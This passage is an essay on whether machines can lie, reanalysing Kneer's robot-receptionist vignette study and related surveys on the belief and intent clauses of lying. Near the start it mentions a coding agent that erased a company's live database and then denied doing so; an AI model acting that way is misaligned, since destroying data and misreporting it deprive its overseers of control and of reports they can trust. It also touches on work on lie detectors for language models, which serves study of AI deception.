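# What ordinary people's judgments about machine lying can establish about how AI lying should be defined

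## What is in dispute, and which clauses of the definition are at stake?

Philosophers most often start by defining lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it. This definition requires two states of mind, a belief and an intention. Human speakers have both, but it is unclear whether a chatbot or a robot has either. It is therefore also unclear whether a machine that produces a false statement can be a liar or only a source of error.

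Most people without special training say that a machine can lie. Kneer's *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021) gave participants a story about a robot receptionist that misinforms a hotel guest, and 92 per cent said that the robot lied, the same share as for a human receptionist. James Hendler, a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, disagrees in *Would AI Lie to You?*, a Communications of the ACM article prompted by a coding agent that erased a company's live database and then denied it. He defines lying as deliberately telling someone an untruth so that they will believe it. He reasons that AI systems intend nothing, so generative AI "cannot tell a lie."

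Hendler also remarks that the question depends entirely on one's definition of lying, not on the AI model. That seems right, but it leaves open what standard a definition has to meet. If the standard is how people already use the word, then the judgments of the 92 per cent look more like evidence against Hendler's definition than like mistakes about robots.

AI researchers have to settle this because they need a definition of lying before they can score a lie detector. *Did you lie?* (2026), a paper on detectors for language models, instructs a judging model to count as a lie any statement that the assistant believes to be false when it makes it. The instruction excludes honest factual errors and does not mention an intention to deceive. If lying did not require a belief that the statement is false either, the judge would be searching transcripts for a belief that some lies don't involve.

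### The traditional definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of Sophie telling Nicole, "I didn't get any homework today." Three conditions must hold for this to be a lie.

Sophie has to make a statement, in words or in other signs with a conventional meaning, such as Morse code or a nod. A faked limp is not a lie, and neither is keeping quiet. (The Encyclopedia treats the requirement that she address another person as a separate condition.)

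She also has to believe that the statement is false (the belief clause). If Sophie has forgotten her homework, she tells Nicole something false but does not lie. On this definition, it does not matter whether the statement is actually false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner under interrogation says that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that he is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied.

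Sophie also has to intend that Nicole believe her. This requirement, the intent clause, means that actors, novelists and people telling jokes don't count as liars. Sophie is still lying if Nicole doesn't believe her.

The belief clause is more widely accepted than the intent clause. In *What does it take to tell a lie?*, Viebahn surveys the debate and reports wide agreement that liars must assert something they disbelieve. Theorists disagree about whether the assertion must also be false, whether the liar has to put it into words, and whether the liar must intend to deceive.

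Philosophers who disagree about the belief clause mostly disagree about how strong it should be. Some require only that the speaker not believe the statement to be true, so someone who flatly asserts it with no idea whether it is true is lying. Others require the speaker to know, not just believe, that the statement is false, a newer account that Marsili argues against in *Lying*. Definitions that leave out the speaker's state of mind are rare, though the Encyclopedia quotes one from 2004 that counts as lying any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information, which would include the faked limp.

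Philosophers disagree about the intent clause. Deceptionists keep it, and some add that the liar must abuse the hearer's trust. Non-deceptionists drop it, and Viebahn sees a considerable shift towards their view over the last two decades. Much of the shift goes back to cases like one Thomas Carson described in 2006. Bill has watched Bob commit a murder, and he knows that the investigator has seen clear video evidence. Bob has threatened to kill Bill if he talks, so Bill tells the investigator, "I didn't see any murder." Bill appears to be lying, yet he can hardly intend to deceive an investigator who he knows won't believe him. Philosophers call this a bald-faced lie.

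### What a single counterexample can do

A clause of the definition is necessary if every lie satisfies it, so one counterexample is enough to show that a clause is not necessary. If Bill lies without intending to deceive, the intent clause is not necessary, even though nearly all liars want their hearers to believe them.

The dispute is therefore over whether the exception is genuine, and a defender of the clause can deny either that the case is a lie or that the intention is missing. Ishani Maitra argues that in a similar case, where a student denies cheating to a dean who has proof of it, the student is not lying because the student only acts as if making an assertion. Jennifer Lackey argues that the same student does intend to be deceptive, because withholding a confession conceals evidence that the dean needs. Viebahn finds neither argument fully convincing, in part because the usual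 versions of the intent clause require an intention that the hearer believe the statement itself, which is different from an intention to conceal evidence.

One can respond in the same two ways when the speaker is a machine, by denying either that the robot lied or that it lacked the belief and the intention.

### Vignette studies and the intentional stance

Ordinary judgments are what people without special training say about a case when asked. Most evidence about them comes from vignette studies, in which participants read a short story and answer questions about it. Researchers compare the answers of groups who read slightly different versions. They stipulate the facts of the story, which can include what the characters think and want.

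The wording of a question can reverse the result. Viebahn describes a dispute over whether speakers lie when they try to lie but accidentally tell the truth, as Sartre's prisoner did. When Turri and Turri (2015) asked whether such a speaker had lied, more than 80 per cent of participants said yes. When they instead offered a choice between "He tried to lie and actually did lie" and "He tried to lie but only thinks he lied", 90 per cent chose the second. Wiegmann and colleagues (2016) suspected that people took the choice to be about whether the statement was false. They added to each option that the statement had turned out to be true, and a clear majority then said that the speaker lied.

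A participant's answer that a speaker lied also reveals little by itself about what the participant thought was going on in the speaker's mind. The better studies ask about that separately. In an example that involves no machine, Krstić and Wiegmann (2022) told participants about Pinocchio, who has a murderer hiding in his house and is afraid to give him away openly. The police know that Pinocchio's nose grows when he is about to lie, and Pinocchio knows that they know. So he tells them that the man definitely isn't there. A clear majority said that Pinocchio lied, and a clear majority also said that he did not intend to deceive the police. Together, these answers count against the intent clause, which the first answer alone could not do.

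Answers to the follow-up question are harder to interpret when they concern a machine. A participant who says that a robot wanted to fool a guest is not necessarily claiming that the robot has a mind. The usual explanation comes from Dennett (1971), *Intentional Systems*, which describes a person playing chess against a computer. The player could in principle predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but neither method works in practice against a good chess computer. The player can instead ask which move would be most reasonable, given the aim of winning and the information the computer has about the board. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Whether the system really has them makes no difference to the prediction, and Dennett is happy to let a doubter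 speak of "belief-analogues" instead.

People can find it useful to say that a machine intended to deceive while leaving open whether anything inside it amounts to an intention. Such descriptions are harder to use with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) agrees that they are often helpful, but points out that changing the prompt easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that a model may respond to a described situation by playing a role in it. A researcher who alters the situation to find out what the model believes may then be unable to tell whether its belief changed or it is playing a role.

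### The argument from machine lies

Put the survey answers together with Hendler's view of machines and an argument against the traditional definition follows.

1. People without special training, asked about machines that make false statements, say that the machines lied.
2. Machines have no beliefs and no intentions.
3. People apply the word "lie" correctly in these cases.
4. So there are lies without a belief that the statement is false and without an intention to deceive, and neither the belief clause nor the intent clause is necessary.

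The argument is valid. If the machines lied without having beliefs or intentions, then neither is necessary for lying. Hendler agrees that machines have no beliefs or intentions but keeps the definition, and so concludes that generative AI cannot lie. Anyone who accepts that conclusion has to explain the survey answers without granting that the machines lied.

Anyone who trusts the surveys and doubts that machines have minds can make this argument. Kneer's data would support it well, but he does not make it. He concludes that intentions to deceive do seem to matter for lying, and that people ascribe such intentions to robots about as readily as to humans. The closest published argument concerns companies and states. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili (2023) observes that it is natural to say Volkswagen lied about its cars' emissions, and arrives at a definition of group lying that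 drops the intent clause but keeps a much broader belief clause. The argument from machines would remove the belief clause entirely, though the need for that clause is the one point on which nearly everyone in the debate agrees.

The premise that machines have no beliefs and no intentions combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. Kneer thinks it fairly unproblematic that a machine can carry information and represent a statement as false, whatever one decides about its intentions. If Kneer is right, the argument affects only the clause requiring an intent to deceive, which non-deceptionists already reject because of human cases. Thormann (2026) describes the attribution of beliefs and intentions to language models as heavily debated, which is too little support for a premise that the argument needs to be true without qualification.

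An argument against both clauses that assumes machines have no beliefs or intentions may also imply that machines cannot lie at all. On one widely accepted account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, making a statement requires a belief about what one's words standardly mean and an intention that the hearer recognise that one is using them that way. A machine without beliefs or intentions would then make no statements, so its outputs could not be lies on any definition that requires a statement. A philosopher writing in The Conversation in 2023 similarly argued that ChatGPT can give false statements but cannot lie, on the grounds that people who tell you it is raining vouch for it, whereas ChatGPT cannot vouch for anything. A defender of the argument against both clauses therefore needs a less demanding account of making a statement, one that a mindless system can satisfy.

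### Where the replies attack

Suppose that machines do lack beliefs and intentions. There are still four ways to resist the conclusion.

Perhaps people speak loosely when they say that a chatbot lied, much as they do when they say that a car refuses to start, which is no reason to redefine "refuse". This would undermine the premise about what people say, because the argument works only if they mean "lied" literally. The programmer Simon Willison is a clear example. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023), he agrees with critics that language models are "fancy matrix arithmetic" without intent, but defends the word "lie" because it warns new users better than "hallucinate" or "confabulate". If survey participants use the word as Willison does, their answers are not evidence that lying can occur without intent.

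Or perhaps people mean it literally and are wrong about the machine. This is projection: they credit the robot with a belief and an intention that it lacks, then apply the usual definition of "lie". If so, the premise that people apply the word correctly is false. A visitor who mistakes a waxwork for a museum guard has not shown that guards need not be alive. On this reply, the survey answers would favour the traditional definition, since people would be calling the robot a liar because they think it meets both clauses. Loose speech and projection can't both explain the same answer, because only a person who projects believes that the robot has the relevant states. Experiments can therefore try to tell the two apart.

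According to the practical-concept reply, "correctly" has two meanings. The everyday word may exist to guide trust, blame and accountability. By that standard, calling a chatbot a liar can be correct, whatever goes on inside it, if doing so puts people on their guard or gets someone to answer for the harm. The conclusion might then be true of the everyday word without helping a researcher who needs to sort systems by mechanism, for instance to separate a model that contradicts its own information from one that was never given the right information.

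Finally, someone could accept everything said about how people use the word "lying" and still deny that usage determines the definition. Philosophers sometimes replace a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose, which they call explication, and an AI researcher could do the same with lying. Carson, who introduced the example of the threatened witness, put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to revise the ordinary concept, and according to Viebahn, few have disagreed since.

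## What do people say when asked whether a machine lied?

The figure of 92 per cent comes from a single short experiment, but it is the most direct evidence on how people describe a machine that tells someone a falsehood. Kneer asked whether people ascribe an intention to deceive to a robot, call its statement a lie as readily as a human's, and blame it as much as they would a human. His answer to all three questions is "a resounding yes". That seems right when the robot's statement is false, but people treat the robot and the human less alike than his summary suggests when the statement happens to be true.

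### The receptionist and the manager

Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Following rules he had registered in advance, he removed anyone who failed an attention check, got a comprehension question wrong, answered in under ten seconds or was not a native speaker of English. That left 333 people, with an average age of 42.

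Participants read about Mary, who manages the Hotel Carlton in London, and Ken, who staffs its reception desk. Ken is an experienced employee who has worked there for several years in one version, and an advanced robot, driven by artificial intelligence, that can make its own decisions in the other. Ken knows that Mary does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be disturbed. One Monday afternoon, a guest asks for the manager. Ken thinks Mary is in her office and would rather be left alone, but he tells the guest that she is not in the hotel at the moment.

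The story has two endings. In one, Mary is in her office doing the paperwork, so Ken's statement is false. In the other, she went out shortly before to run some errands, so his statement is true, but he doesn't know it. Two kinds of receptionist and two endings make four stories, and each participant read one.

Participants did not have to decide whether a robot can believe anything, because Kneer's story says what the speaker "thinks", in the same words for the robot as for the human. The robot also has a man's name, and Kneer calls it "he". The story does not mention a wish to mislead the guest, so participants had to infer an intention to deceive from what Ken thinks and what he tells the guest. Kneer varied who was speaking and whether the statement was true, but not what the speaker believed.

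Participants then answered five questions:

1. Did Ken lie?
2. Did Ken intend to deceive the guest?
3. Did Ken actually deceive the guest?
4. Is what Ken said true or false?
5. How much blame does Ken deserve, from 1 (none at all) to 7 (a lot)?

The first three questions allowed only "yes" or "no". The fourth tested comprehension, and Kneer removed people who got it wrong. That probably explains why the final sample had 190 people who read the false ending and only 143 who read the true one, since random assignment should have produced groups of about the same size. Most of the people removed had presumably read that Mary was out and still answered that Ken's statement was false. The 143 who remained had at least understood that it was true.

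### Lie attributions

When Ken's statement was false, 92 per cent said that the human lied, and the same percentage said that the robot lied. When it was accidentally true, the figures fell to 75 per cent for the human and 64 per cent for the robot. Most people, then, will call a true statement a lie if the speaker thought it was false, whether the speaker is a human or a robot.

The difference between 75 and 64 per cent was not statistically significant. If people treated the two receptionists alike, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in eight (p = .125). But with only about 70 people in each group, that is weak evidence that they did. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 points higher for the robot to 27 points higher for the human. The result for false statements is very clear, but people may well be more reluctant to call the robot a liar when its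 statement is accidentally true, and the experiment was too small to tell whether they are.

### Working out the intention figures

Kneer shows the answers about intention in a bar chart without giving the percentages, but readers can calculate them from his regression table.

The regression is logistic, which means that it deals in odds: the number of people who gave an answer divided by the number who didn't. To get the natural logarithm of a group's odds, one adds up the coefficients that apply to that group. For the question about intention they are:

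- −1.718 for the starting group, who read about a robot whose statement is false
- +0.156 if Ken is human
- +0.430 if the statement is true
- −2.380 on top of these if Ken is human and the statement is true

These must be the odds of "no", because only that reading fits the matching table for lie attributions, where Kneer also gives the percentages. The starting coefficient in that table is −2.497, and e to the power −2.497 is 0.082. If those were the odds of "yes", only about 8 per cent would have said that the robot lied. If they are the odds of "no", the share who said that it lied is 1/(1 + 0.082), or 92 per cent, which is the figure he reports. The same reading also gives the reported percentages for the other three groups.

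The share who ascribed an intention to deceive is therefore 1/(1 + odds of "no"):

| Ken and his statement | Sum of coefficients | Odds of "no" | Said Ken intended to deceive | Said Ken lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, false | −1.718 | 0.179 | 85% | 92% |
| Human, false | −1.562 | 0.210 | 83% | 92% |
| Robot, true | −1.288 | 0.276 | 78% | 64% |
| Human, true | −3.512 | 0.030 | 97% | 75% |

People ascribed the intention to the robot as often as to the human when the statement was false. When it was accidentally true, they ascribed the intention to the human more often, by 19 points, which is far too large a gap to put down to chance (p < .001). Kneer reports that people were "somewhat more willing" to ascribe the intention to the human in this case, but in his discussion he again says that they treat the two by and large alike.

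Most of the gap comes from a rise in the human's figure, from 83 to 97 per cent. The robot's figure falls from 85 to 78 per cent, which could easily be noise. Kneer does not explain the rise. The comprehension question may have screened out less attentive readers, but people who read about the robot had to pass it too, and the robot's figure did not rise.

He suggests that the gap in intention probably explains why fewer people said that the robot lied when its statement was true. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because when the human receptionist's statement was true, people were more likely to ascribe intention to the receptionist and yet less likely to say that the receptionist lied.

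The false versions produced a smaller mismatch, with 92 per cent of participants seeing a lie but only 83 to 85 per cent seeing an intention to deceive. Prompted by a reviewer, Kneer suggests that some participants read the case as an "indifferent lie", one told without caring whether the hearer is deceived. He expects that more participants would have seen an intention to deceive if the story had given a clearer motive.

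### Actual deception and blame

People's judgments of whether Ken had deceived the guest depended almost entirely on whether his statement turned out to be true. By the same arithmetic, 97 per cent said the robot had deceived the guest and 98 per cent said the human had when the statement was false, compared with 18 and 16 per cent when it was true. This makes sense, because a guest who is told that Mary is out, when she is out, has learned something correct. The low percentages also mean that many of the people who called Ken a liar in the true version did not think he had deceived the guest.

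Participants blamed the robot as much as the human with either ending. They blamed both less when the statement was accidentally true, though Ken's thoughts and words are the same in both endings. Kneer connects this with earlier findings on moral luck, the tendency to blame people less when their bad conduct happens to turn out well.

However, people do not always blame robots and humans equally. Kneer contrasts his result with earlier dilemma studies by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which participants thought it more wrong for a human than for a robot to sacrifice one person for the good of four.

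### Whether people see someone behind the machine

Kneer asked how much blame Ken deserved, but not how much anyone else did. Participants who thought the hotel or the robot's manufacturer was at fault had no way to say so.

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024), 498 participants each read one of three stories about a robot and explained, in their own words, whether they thought anyone else in it had behaved deceptively. In the story that involves a lie, a care robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home. The robot knows that he died about three years ago, but tells her that he will be home soon. Of the participants who read this story, 79 per cent named nobody besides the robot, and 36 people mentioned a programmer or developer.

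The answers were very different for a robot housekeeper that secretly films a guest in a rented house. Only 20 per cent named nobody else. The person they had in mind was usually the owner or manager of the house, whom 111 participants mentioned, compared with 16 who mentioned a programmer or creator. (In the third story a robot complains of being sore while it helps a colleague to carry a couch, and 75 per cent named nobody else.)

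One obvious explanation is that the owner of a rented house might want the footage, whereas nobody stands to gain much from misleading Maria. But readers also learn that Maria's robot has knowledge and something like a reason for what it tells her, while they learn nothing about what the housekeeper robot knows or wants and so have to look elsewhere for a motive. The study can't separate these explanations. Kneer's story resembles Maria's in that it tells readers what Ken is thinking, which may have helped to keep their attention on Ken.

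When the machine is a real chatbot, people seem to hold its makers responsible more often than the chatbot itself. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) reports a survey of 220 people in Britain and the United States who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. Asked who was responsible for its potentially misleading answers, 50 per cent chose its designers or creators, 21 per cent chose ChatGPT itself and 10 per cent chose the users.

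Comparing the 21 per cent with the blame that Kneer's robot received does not show that people have stopped blaming machines, because the questions are too different. A participant can give Ken a 6 out of 7 for blame and still think that his manufacturer deserves a 7, but someone who has to pick one responsible party must leave the others out. Holding designers responsible for a falsehood is also not the same as accusing them of deception, which is what Rosero and colleagues asked about.

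The survey also provides little evidence about lying. Zhan and colleagues use "deceptive" for any false, inaccurate or misleading output. They call this "banal" deception, a term from the media scholar Simone Natale, and think it requires no aim or understanding from the chatbot. They surveyed only people who reported having received deceptive answers from ChatGPT, and had them choose the types of deception from a ready-made list. Of the 220 respondents, 118 reported oversimplified answers, 104 outdated information and 87 factual inaccuracies, while only 36 reported fabricated stories. A human adviser who gives outdated information has made a mistake but has not necessarily lied. Judging by the published description, the researchers never asked whether ChatGPT had lied, so the survey provides no judgments about lying to compare with Kneer's.

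### Asking about a chatbot

In *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, Lee and Hahn (2024) did ask people whether a chatbot had lied, though for another purpose. Their 137 Korean participants, mostly young adults, first discussed a stressful experience with a scripted chatbot named Allen. They then saw a cartoon in which the chatbot receives a gift it did not want and, when the giver asks, says that it likes the gift. Participants judged whether the chatbot had lied and then wrote down why they thought it had given that answer.

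Lee and Hahn do not report how many people said the chatbot lied; they were interested in how people explained its answer. Of the 137 people, 83 explained it by something in the chatbot's mind, for instance that it might not want to hurt the giver's feelings. Some of the other 54 pointed to the chatbot's algorithm.

About four in ten explained a white lie without mentioning any thought, feeling or motive, even though the cartoon had already given the chatbot a disappointed wish. They had also just filled in a questionnaire about whether Allen could think or feel, which, if anything, should have made them more likely to mention mental states. In Kneer's experiment, only 15 per cent declined to attribute an intention to a robot whose statement was false. This difference may arise partly because it is easier to agree with someone else's description of a mental state than to come up with one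 unprompted.

Newer work does not seem to have filled the gap. Alex Wiegmann, who has run many of the experiments on lying by humans, edited a collection of research on the subject in 2025. Bauer (2025) lists its ten chapters in *Hot Off The Press*. Their topics include fake news, gestures and courtroom perjury. No title mentions robots or AI, and Kneer's chapter is about assertion and retraction.

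No published experiment from 2025–26 or earlier appears to vary what the machine believes and then ask people whether it lied. The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay published such a study of human speakers in 1981, as Kneer recounts. They used eight stories to cover every combination of three features: whether the statement is false, whether the speaker believes it to be false, and whether the speaker intends to deceive. The speaker's belief mattered most to whether people saw a lie, and the actual falsity of the statement mattered least.

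A robot version would need only small changes to the hotel story. Ken's information could be out of date, so that he thinks Mary has left when she is upstairs, or the story could leave out the sentence about what he thinks. Without such a comparison, nobody knows how many of the 92 per cent would still call the robot a liar if it had merely been wrong. That number would be the most useful one for judging the belief clause.

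### How far the 92 per cent can stretch

Kneer used one story, about the kind of small, familiar lie a receptionist might tell to keep the boss's afternoon free. Other settings can produce quite different judgments about machines. In work with Mikalonytė that Kneer describes in a note, participants were willing to call an AI system's painting art, but not to say that the system wanted to make a painting or believed it was making one. If people attribute intentions to a machine in Kneer's story but not when it paints, it is risky to assume that they would judge a medical chatbot or a coding agent as they judged Ken. Kneer asks for replications with other scenarios and methods, including laboratory studies with physical robots.

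His participants were also all native English speakers in the United States who do paid tasks online, so the experiment can't show whether speakers of other languages would use their own words for lying in the same way.

Kneer's paper also predates the release of ChatGPT by more than a year and a half. He submitted it in February 2021, and most of his participants had probably never talked to a machine that could hold a conversation, so they had to imagine one. Five years later, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots came first, with 29 per cent, while robots and science fiction together got 8 per cent. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a book title may be ready to say "it got something wrong" instead of "it lied". The first description doesn't fit Ken, because readers know that he thinks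 the opposite of what he tells the guest.

The last limit is the yes/no question itself, because answers depend heavily on the options offered. In 2021 Turri and Turri returned to speakers who accidentally tell the truth. In their story, Karen thinks her children swam in a neighbour's pool and tells him they didn't, which happens to be true. When participants chose between two descriptions, 74 per cent picked the one saying that Karen "thinks she lied but did not actually lie". On this view, a plain yes/no question overstates how many people think the speaker lied, because they answer from the speaker's point of view and forget that the statement was true.

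Follow-up experiments count against that view. When people were asked plainly whether Karen lied, about 73 per cent answered "yes", and telling them to answer from their own perspective and use all the facts made no difference. Of 266 people who chose "thinks she lied but did not actually lie", 58 per cent then classified their answer as meaning that Karen did lie. The plain question therefore seems to be the better measure, which gives some reason to trust Kneer's figures of 75 and 64 per cent.

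Those experiments concerned a human speaker, though, and the dispute was over whether a lie has to be false. Participants judging a robot might also want to say that it lied in a manner of speaking, or that it did what someone had built it to do, but Kneer's participants could only tick "yes" or "no".

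## Do these answers show that belief and intent are inessential to lying?

Even if robots have no beliefs or intentions, the fact that 92 per cent of people say a robot lied does not show that lying requires neither. Kneer told them that the robot, Ken, thought Mary was in her office, and most of them said that Ken intended to deceive the guest. They may have called him a liar because, as far as they could tell, he met the traditional definition.

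A participant's judgment that the robot lied counts against the intent clause only if the same participant also says that the robot did not intend to deceive. It counts against the belief clause only if she also says that the robot did not believe its statement to be false.

If participants said that Ken lied because they thought he meant to deceive, their answers don't show that there are lies without intentions, even if machines have none. Correcting participants about Ken's intention would remove their reason for saying that he lied. Someone who still concludes from their answers that he lied without intent is accepting what they said about the lie and rejecting what they said about the intention, although they answered both questions within a minute or so of each other.

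### Nobody asked about belief

Kneer told participants what Ken thought but didn't ask them about it. A participant who thought that a robot can't believe anything but still called Ken a liar would be evidence for the argument against the belief clause, but her answers would look the same as everyone else's.

We also cannot assume that participants accept whatever they read about a character's mind. In *Lying by explaining*, Gaszczyk and Krogulska (2024) told people about a physics teacher who explains the atom with a model he knows to be false, then asked whether the teacher knew that his explanation was false. In the first experiment, about a third of those who read that the teacher meant well failed this check, even though the story included an explicit statement that he knew. If people resist a plain statement about what a human teacher knows, some of Kneer's participants may well have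 resisted the statement that a robot "thinks" something, and there is no way to tell how many.

So the hotel experiment provides no evidence for or against the belief clause, since Kneer never tested a version without the belief.

### How many people gave both answers

Kneer did ask about intention, but his tables give the totals for each question separately, so we can't tell from them exactly how many people answered both that Ken lied and that he did not intend to deceive. The totals do set limits on that number.

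It helps to work with people instead of percentages. The standard errors in his regression tables reveal how many people were in each group. For the robot whose statement was false, the coefficient for lying is −2.497 and its standard error is 0.393. Seven people who said "no" and 85 who said "yes" produce both figures:

- ln(7/85) = −2.497
- √(1/7 + 1/85) = 0.393

That makes 92 participants in this group (the match with 92 per cent is a coincidence). By the same method, 14 of them (15 per cent) denied that the robot intended to deceive.

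Only seven people denied that the robot lied, so at least seven of the 14 who denied the intention must have said that it lied. All 14 may have said so. Between seven and 14 people, or about 8 to 15 per cent, therefore gave both answers. In general, the overlap between two answers is at least the sum of their shares minus 100 per cent, and at most the smaller share.

The other three groups can be worked out in the same way:

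| Ken and his statement | Participants | Said Ken lied | Denied an intention to deceive | Gave both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, false | 92 | 85 | 14 | 7 to 14 |
| Human, false | 98 | 90 | 17 | 9 to 17 |
| Robot, true | 74 | 47 | 16 | 0 to 16 |
| Human, true | 69 | 52 | 2 | 0 to 2 |

A single genuine counterexample refutes a necessary condition, but the seven people who gave this pair of answers supply a minority opinion about one case, not seven counterexamples. At least 71 of the 92 participants said both that the robot lied and that it intended to deceive, as we would expect on the traditional definition. The minority opinion is also not peculiar to robots, since between 9 and 17 per cent of participants gave the same pair of answers about the human receptionist when the statement was false.

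The totals don't even show whether the intention mattered to people who judged the robot. If seven people denied the intention but said that the robot lied, they would be only half of those who denied it, while everyone who ascribed it would have said that the robot lied. The intention would then look very important. If all 14 people who denied the intention said that the robot lied, compared with 91 per cent of those who ascribed it, the intention would look irrelevant. Kneer has posted his data online, so anyone can find the exact number by comparing the two columns.

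### Indifferent lies

One of Kneer's reviewers suggested that those 7 to 14 people may have taken Ken to be telling an indifferent lie, without caring whether the guest believed him. This reading of the hotel story is plausible, because Ken wants the guest to leave Mary alone. If the guest leaves convinced that Mary is upstairs and avoiding visitors, Ken still gets what he wanted.

The term "indifferent lie" comes from *No need for an intention to deceive?* (Rutschmann and Wiegmann, 2017). Each participant read one of five stories and was asked whether it contained a lie, whether the speaker intended to deceive somebody, and how wrong the behaviour was. Participants judged that the indifferent speakers lied and that they did not intend to deceive. They also thought lying was wrong whether or not the speaker intended to deceive.

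The philosopher Vladimir Krstić objected that indifferent liars still deceive their hearers intentionally. Wiegmann and Rutschmann (2020), in *Intending to deceive versus deceiving intentionally in indifferent lies*, agreed but denied that this rescues the intent clause, because deceiving someone intentionally is different from intending to deceive them. A man who mows his lawn at six in the morning, knowing he will wake the neighbours, arguably wakes them intentionally, even though waking them is not his aim. Wiegmann and Rutschmann gave 268 people a new story about an indifferent lie and asked about both. Most said the speaker deceived the hearer intentionally, and most denied that she had an intention to deceive.

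That is good evidence against the intent clause in its usual form, though a defender can widen the clause. Krstić does this in *Lying: revisiting the 'intending to deceive' condition* (2023), arguing that many supposed cases of lying without deceptive intent involve a less obvious kind of it. The liar may deceive as a known side effect of doing something else, help to sustain an existing false belief, or mislead people about what she is up to. If the clause covers all of these, people who answer "no" with only the usual kind of intent in mind haven't shown that the clause is unmet.

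The same problem affects the 14 people who denied the robot's intention. Kneer asked them whether Ken intended to deceive the guest and whether he actually did, but not whether he deceived the guest intentionally. They might have said yes, as most of Wiegmann and Rutschmann's participants did about a human. So their answers could count against the usual intent clause but not against Krstić's.

### What happened with bald-faced lies

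In research on human liars, lie attributions looked like evidence against the intent clause until someone also asked whether people thought the speakers intended to deceive. The cases were bald-faced lies like the threatened witness's. As Viebahn recounts, Arico and Fallis (2013) presented people with six such cases, and virtually everyone said that the speakers lied. This seemed to strongly support dropping the clause, if such speakers can't intend to deceive, but Arico and Fallis had not asked participants about intent.

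In 2016, Jörg Meibauer asked participants whether bald-faced liars intend to deceive, and they said yes. Rutschmann and Wiegmann found the same a year later. Their participants judged every bald-faced lie to be a lie, but also widely ascribed an intention to deceive. The philosophers who invented these cases had reasoned that nobody can rationally intend to deceive a person who already knows the truth. Participants apparently did not reason that way, or perhaps they thought the speaker still hoped to be believed. Either way, their answers were no longer evidence that people recognise lies told without an intention to deceive.

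Anyone who infers from the robot study that lying needs no intention repeats this mistake, though Kneer did ask the second question, and most people said yes.

The clearest human evidence against requiring an intent to deceive comes from lies that give themselves away, such as Pinocchio's. Krstić and Wiegmann (2022) used such lies in *Bald-Faced Lies, Blushing, and Noses that Grow* because earlier stories had a weakness: everyone in them is supposed to know beforehand that the statement is false. Most of their participants said that the speakers lied without intending to deceive. Among people who read about the false statement made by Kneer's robot, at most 15 per cent said that the robot lied without intending to deceive.

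There is a respectable case against the intent clause in its usual form, but it rests on human examples. It doesn't depend on whether machines have minds, and the robot study adds very little to it.

### Teachers who say false things

Gaszczyk and Krogulska think the case against the intent clause has gone too far. Most philosophers who reject the clause say that a lie is just an insincere assertion, one the speaker believes to be false. Gaszczyk and Krogulska looked for an insincere assertion that people would not call a lie, and found an example in the classroom.

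John teaches physics at a summer camp for primary school children. He explains the Bohr model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun, though he knows it is false. He says the same words in two versions of the story. In one, he chooses the model because a more accurate one would only confuse the children. In the other, he wants to deceive them about the real structure of an atom.

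The first experiment had 120 participants, half of whom read about teachers who meant well and half about teachers who meant to deceive. Each participant also read a story about evolution. A second experiment, with new participants, used a teacher who says that the planets move in circles and another who teaches Newton's laws while knowing that more accurate theories exist. These are the shares who agreed that the teacher was lying:

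| What the teacher explained | Teacher meant well | Teacher meant to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| The atom | 32% | 70% |
| Evolution | 43% | 78% |
| The solar system | 57% | 90% |
| Laws of motion | 37% | 78% |

An intention to deceive raised lie attributions by 33 to 41 points, depending on the story. In three of the four stories, most people did not think the well-meaning teacher was lying, even though he asserted something he knew to be false. This is hard to explain if insincere assertion is all it takes to lie.

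It doesn't follow that the intention is necessary. Being tall makes someone much more likely to play professional basketball, but some players are short. In the story about the solar system, a majority said that the teacher lied even though he meant well. Their judgments may not be counterexamples to the intent clause, because Gaszczyk and Krogulska didn't ask about his intention. They asked only whether he was lying, whether he knew his explanation was false and whether he had explained the subject. Some participants may have decided that a teacher who could have said "ellipse" as easily as "circle" intended to deceive.

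The well-meaning John is also a problem for the traditional definition. He wants the children to believe the Bohr model, at least for now, though he thinks it is false. If intending to deceive just means intending someone to believe what you think is false, then John intends to deceive in both versions. Gaszczyk and Krogulska admit this in a note and say the clause would need different wording, perhaps Jennifer Lackey's, on which a liar aims to conceal information. They also consider an alternative that doesn't mention intent to deceive, on which lying involves an insincere assertion that reflects badly on the speaker's character as a source of information. Their stories can't distinguish these proposals very well. The deceptive John also knows that a better explanation would mean much more work for him, so participants may have been reacting to a bad teacher as much as to a deceptive one.

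A third experiment added a version that left out the teacher's intention, and people judged that teacher about as leniently as the one who meant well. The hotel story doesn't mention an intention either, but 85 per cent of those who read about the robot making a false statement attributed one to it. People seem to fill in a missing intention from the speaker's role, giving a teacher the benefit of the doubt but suspecting a receptionist who is keeping people from the manager. If they treat machines similarly, they might judge a chatbot leniently for telling a ten-year-old that electrons orbit the nucleus, but not for telling a customer that the refund department is closed. No one seems to have tested this.

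### A case for weaker clauses that doesn't rest on surveys

Marsili's work on group lies offers a better argument for weakening the definition than anything in the robot data. He asks what it takes for a company or government to lie, and constructs cases that the traditional definition gets wrong.

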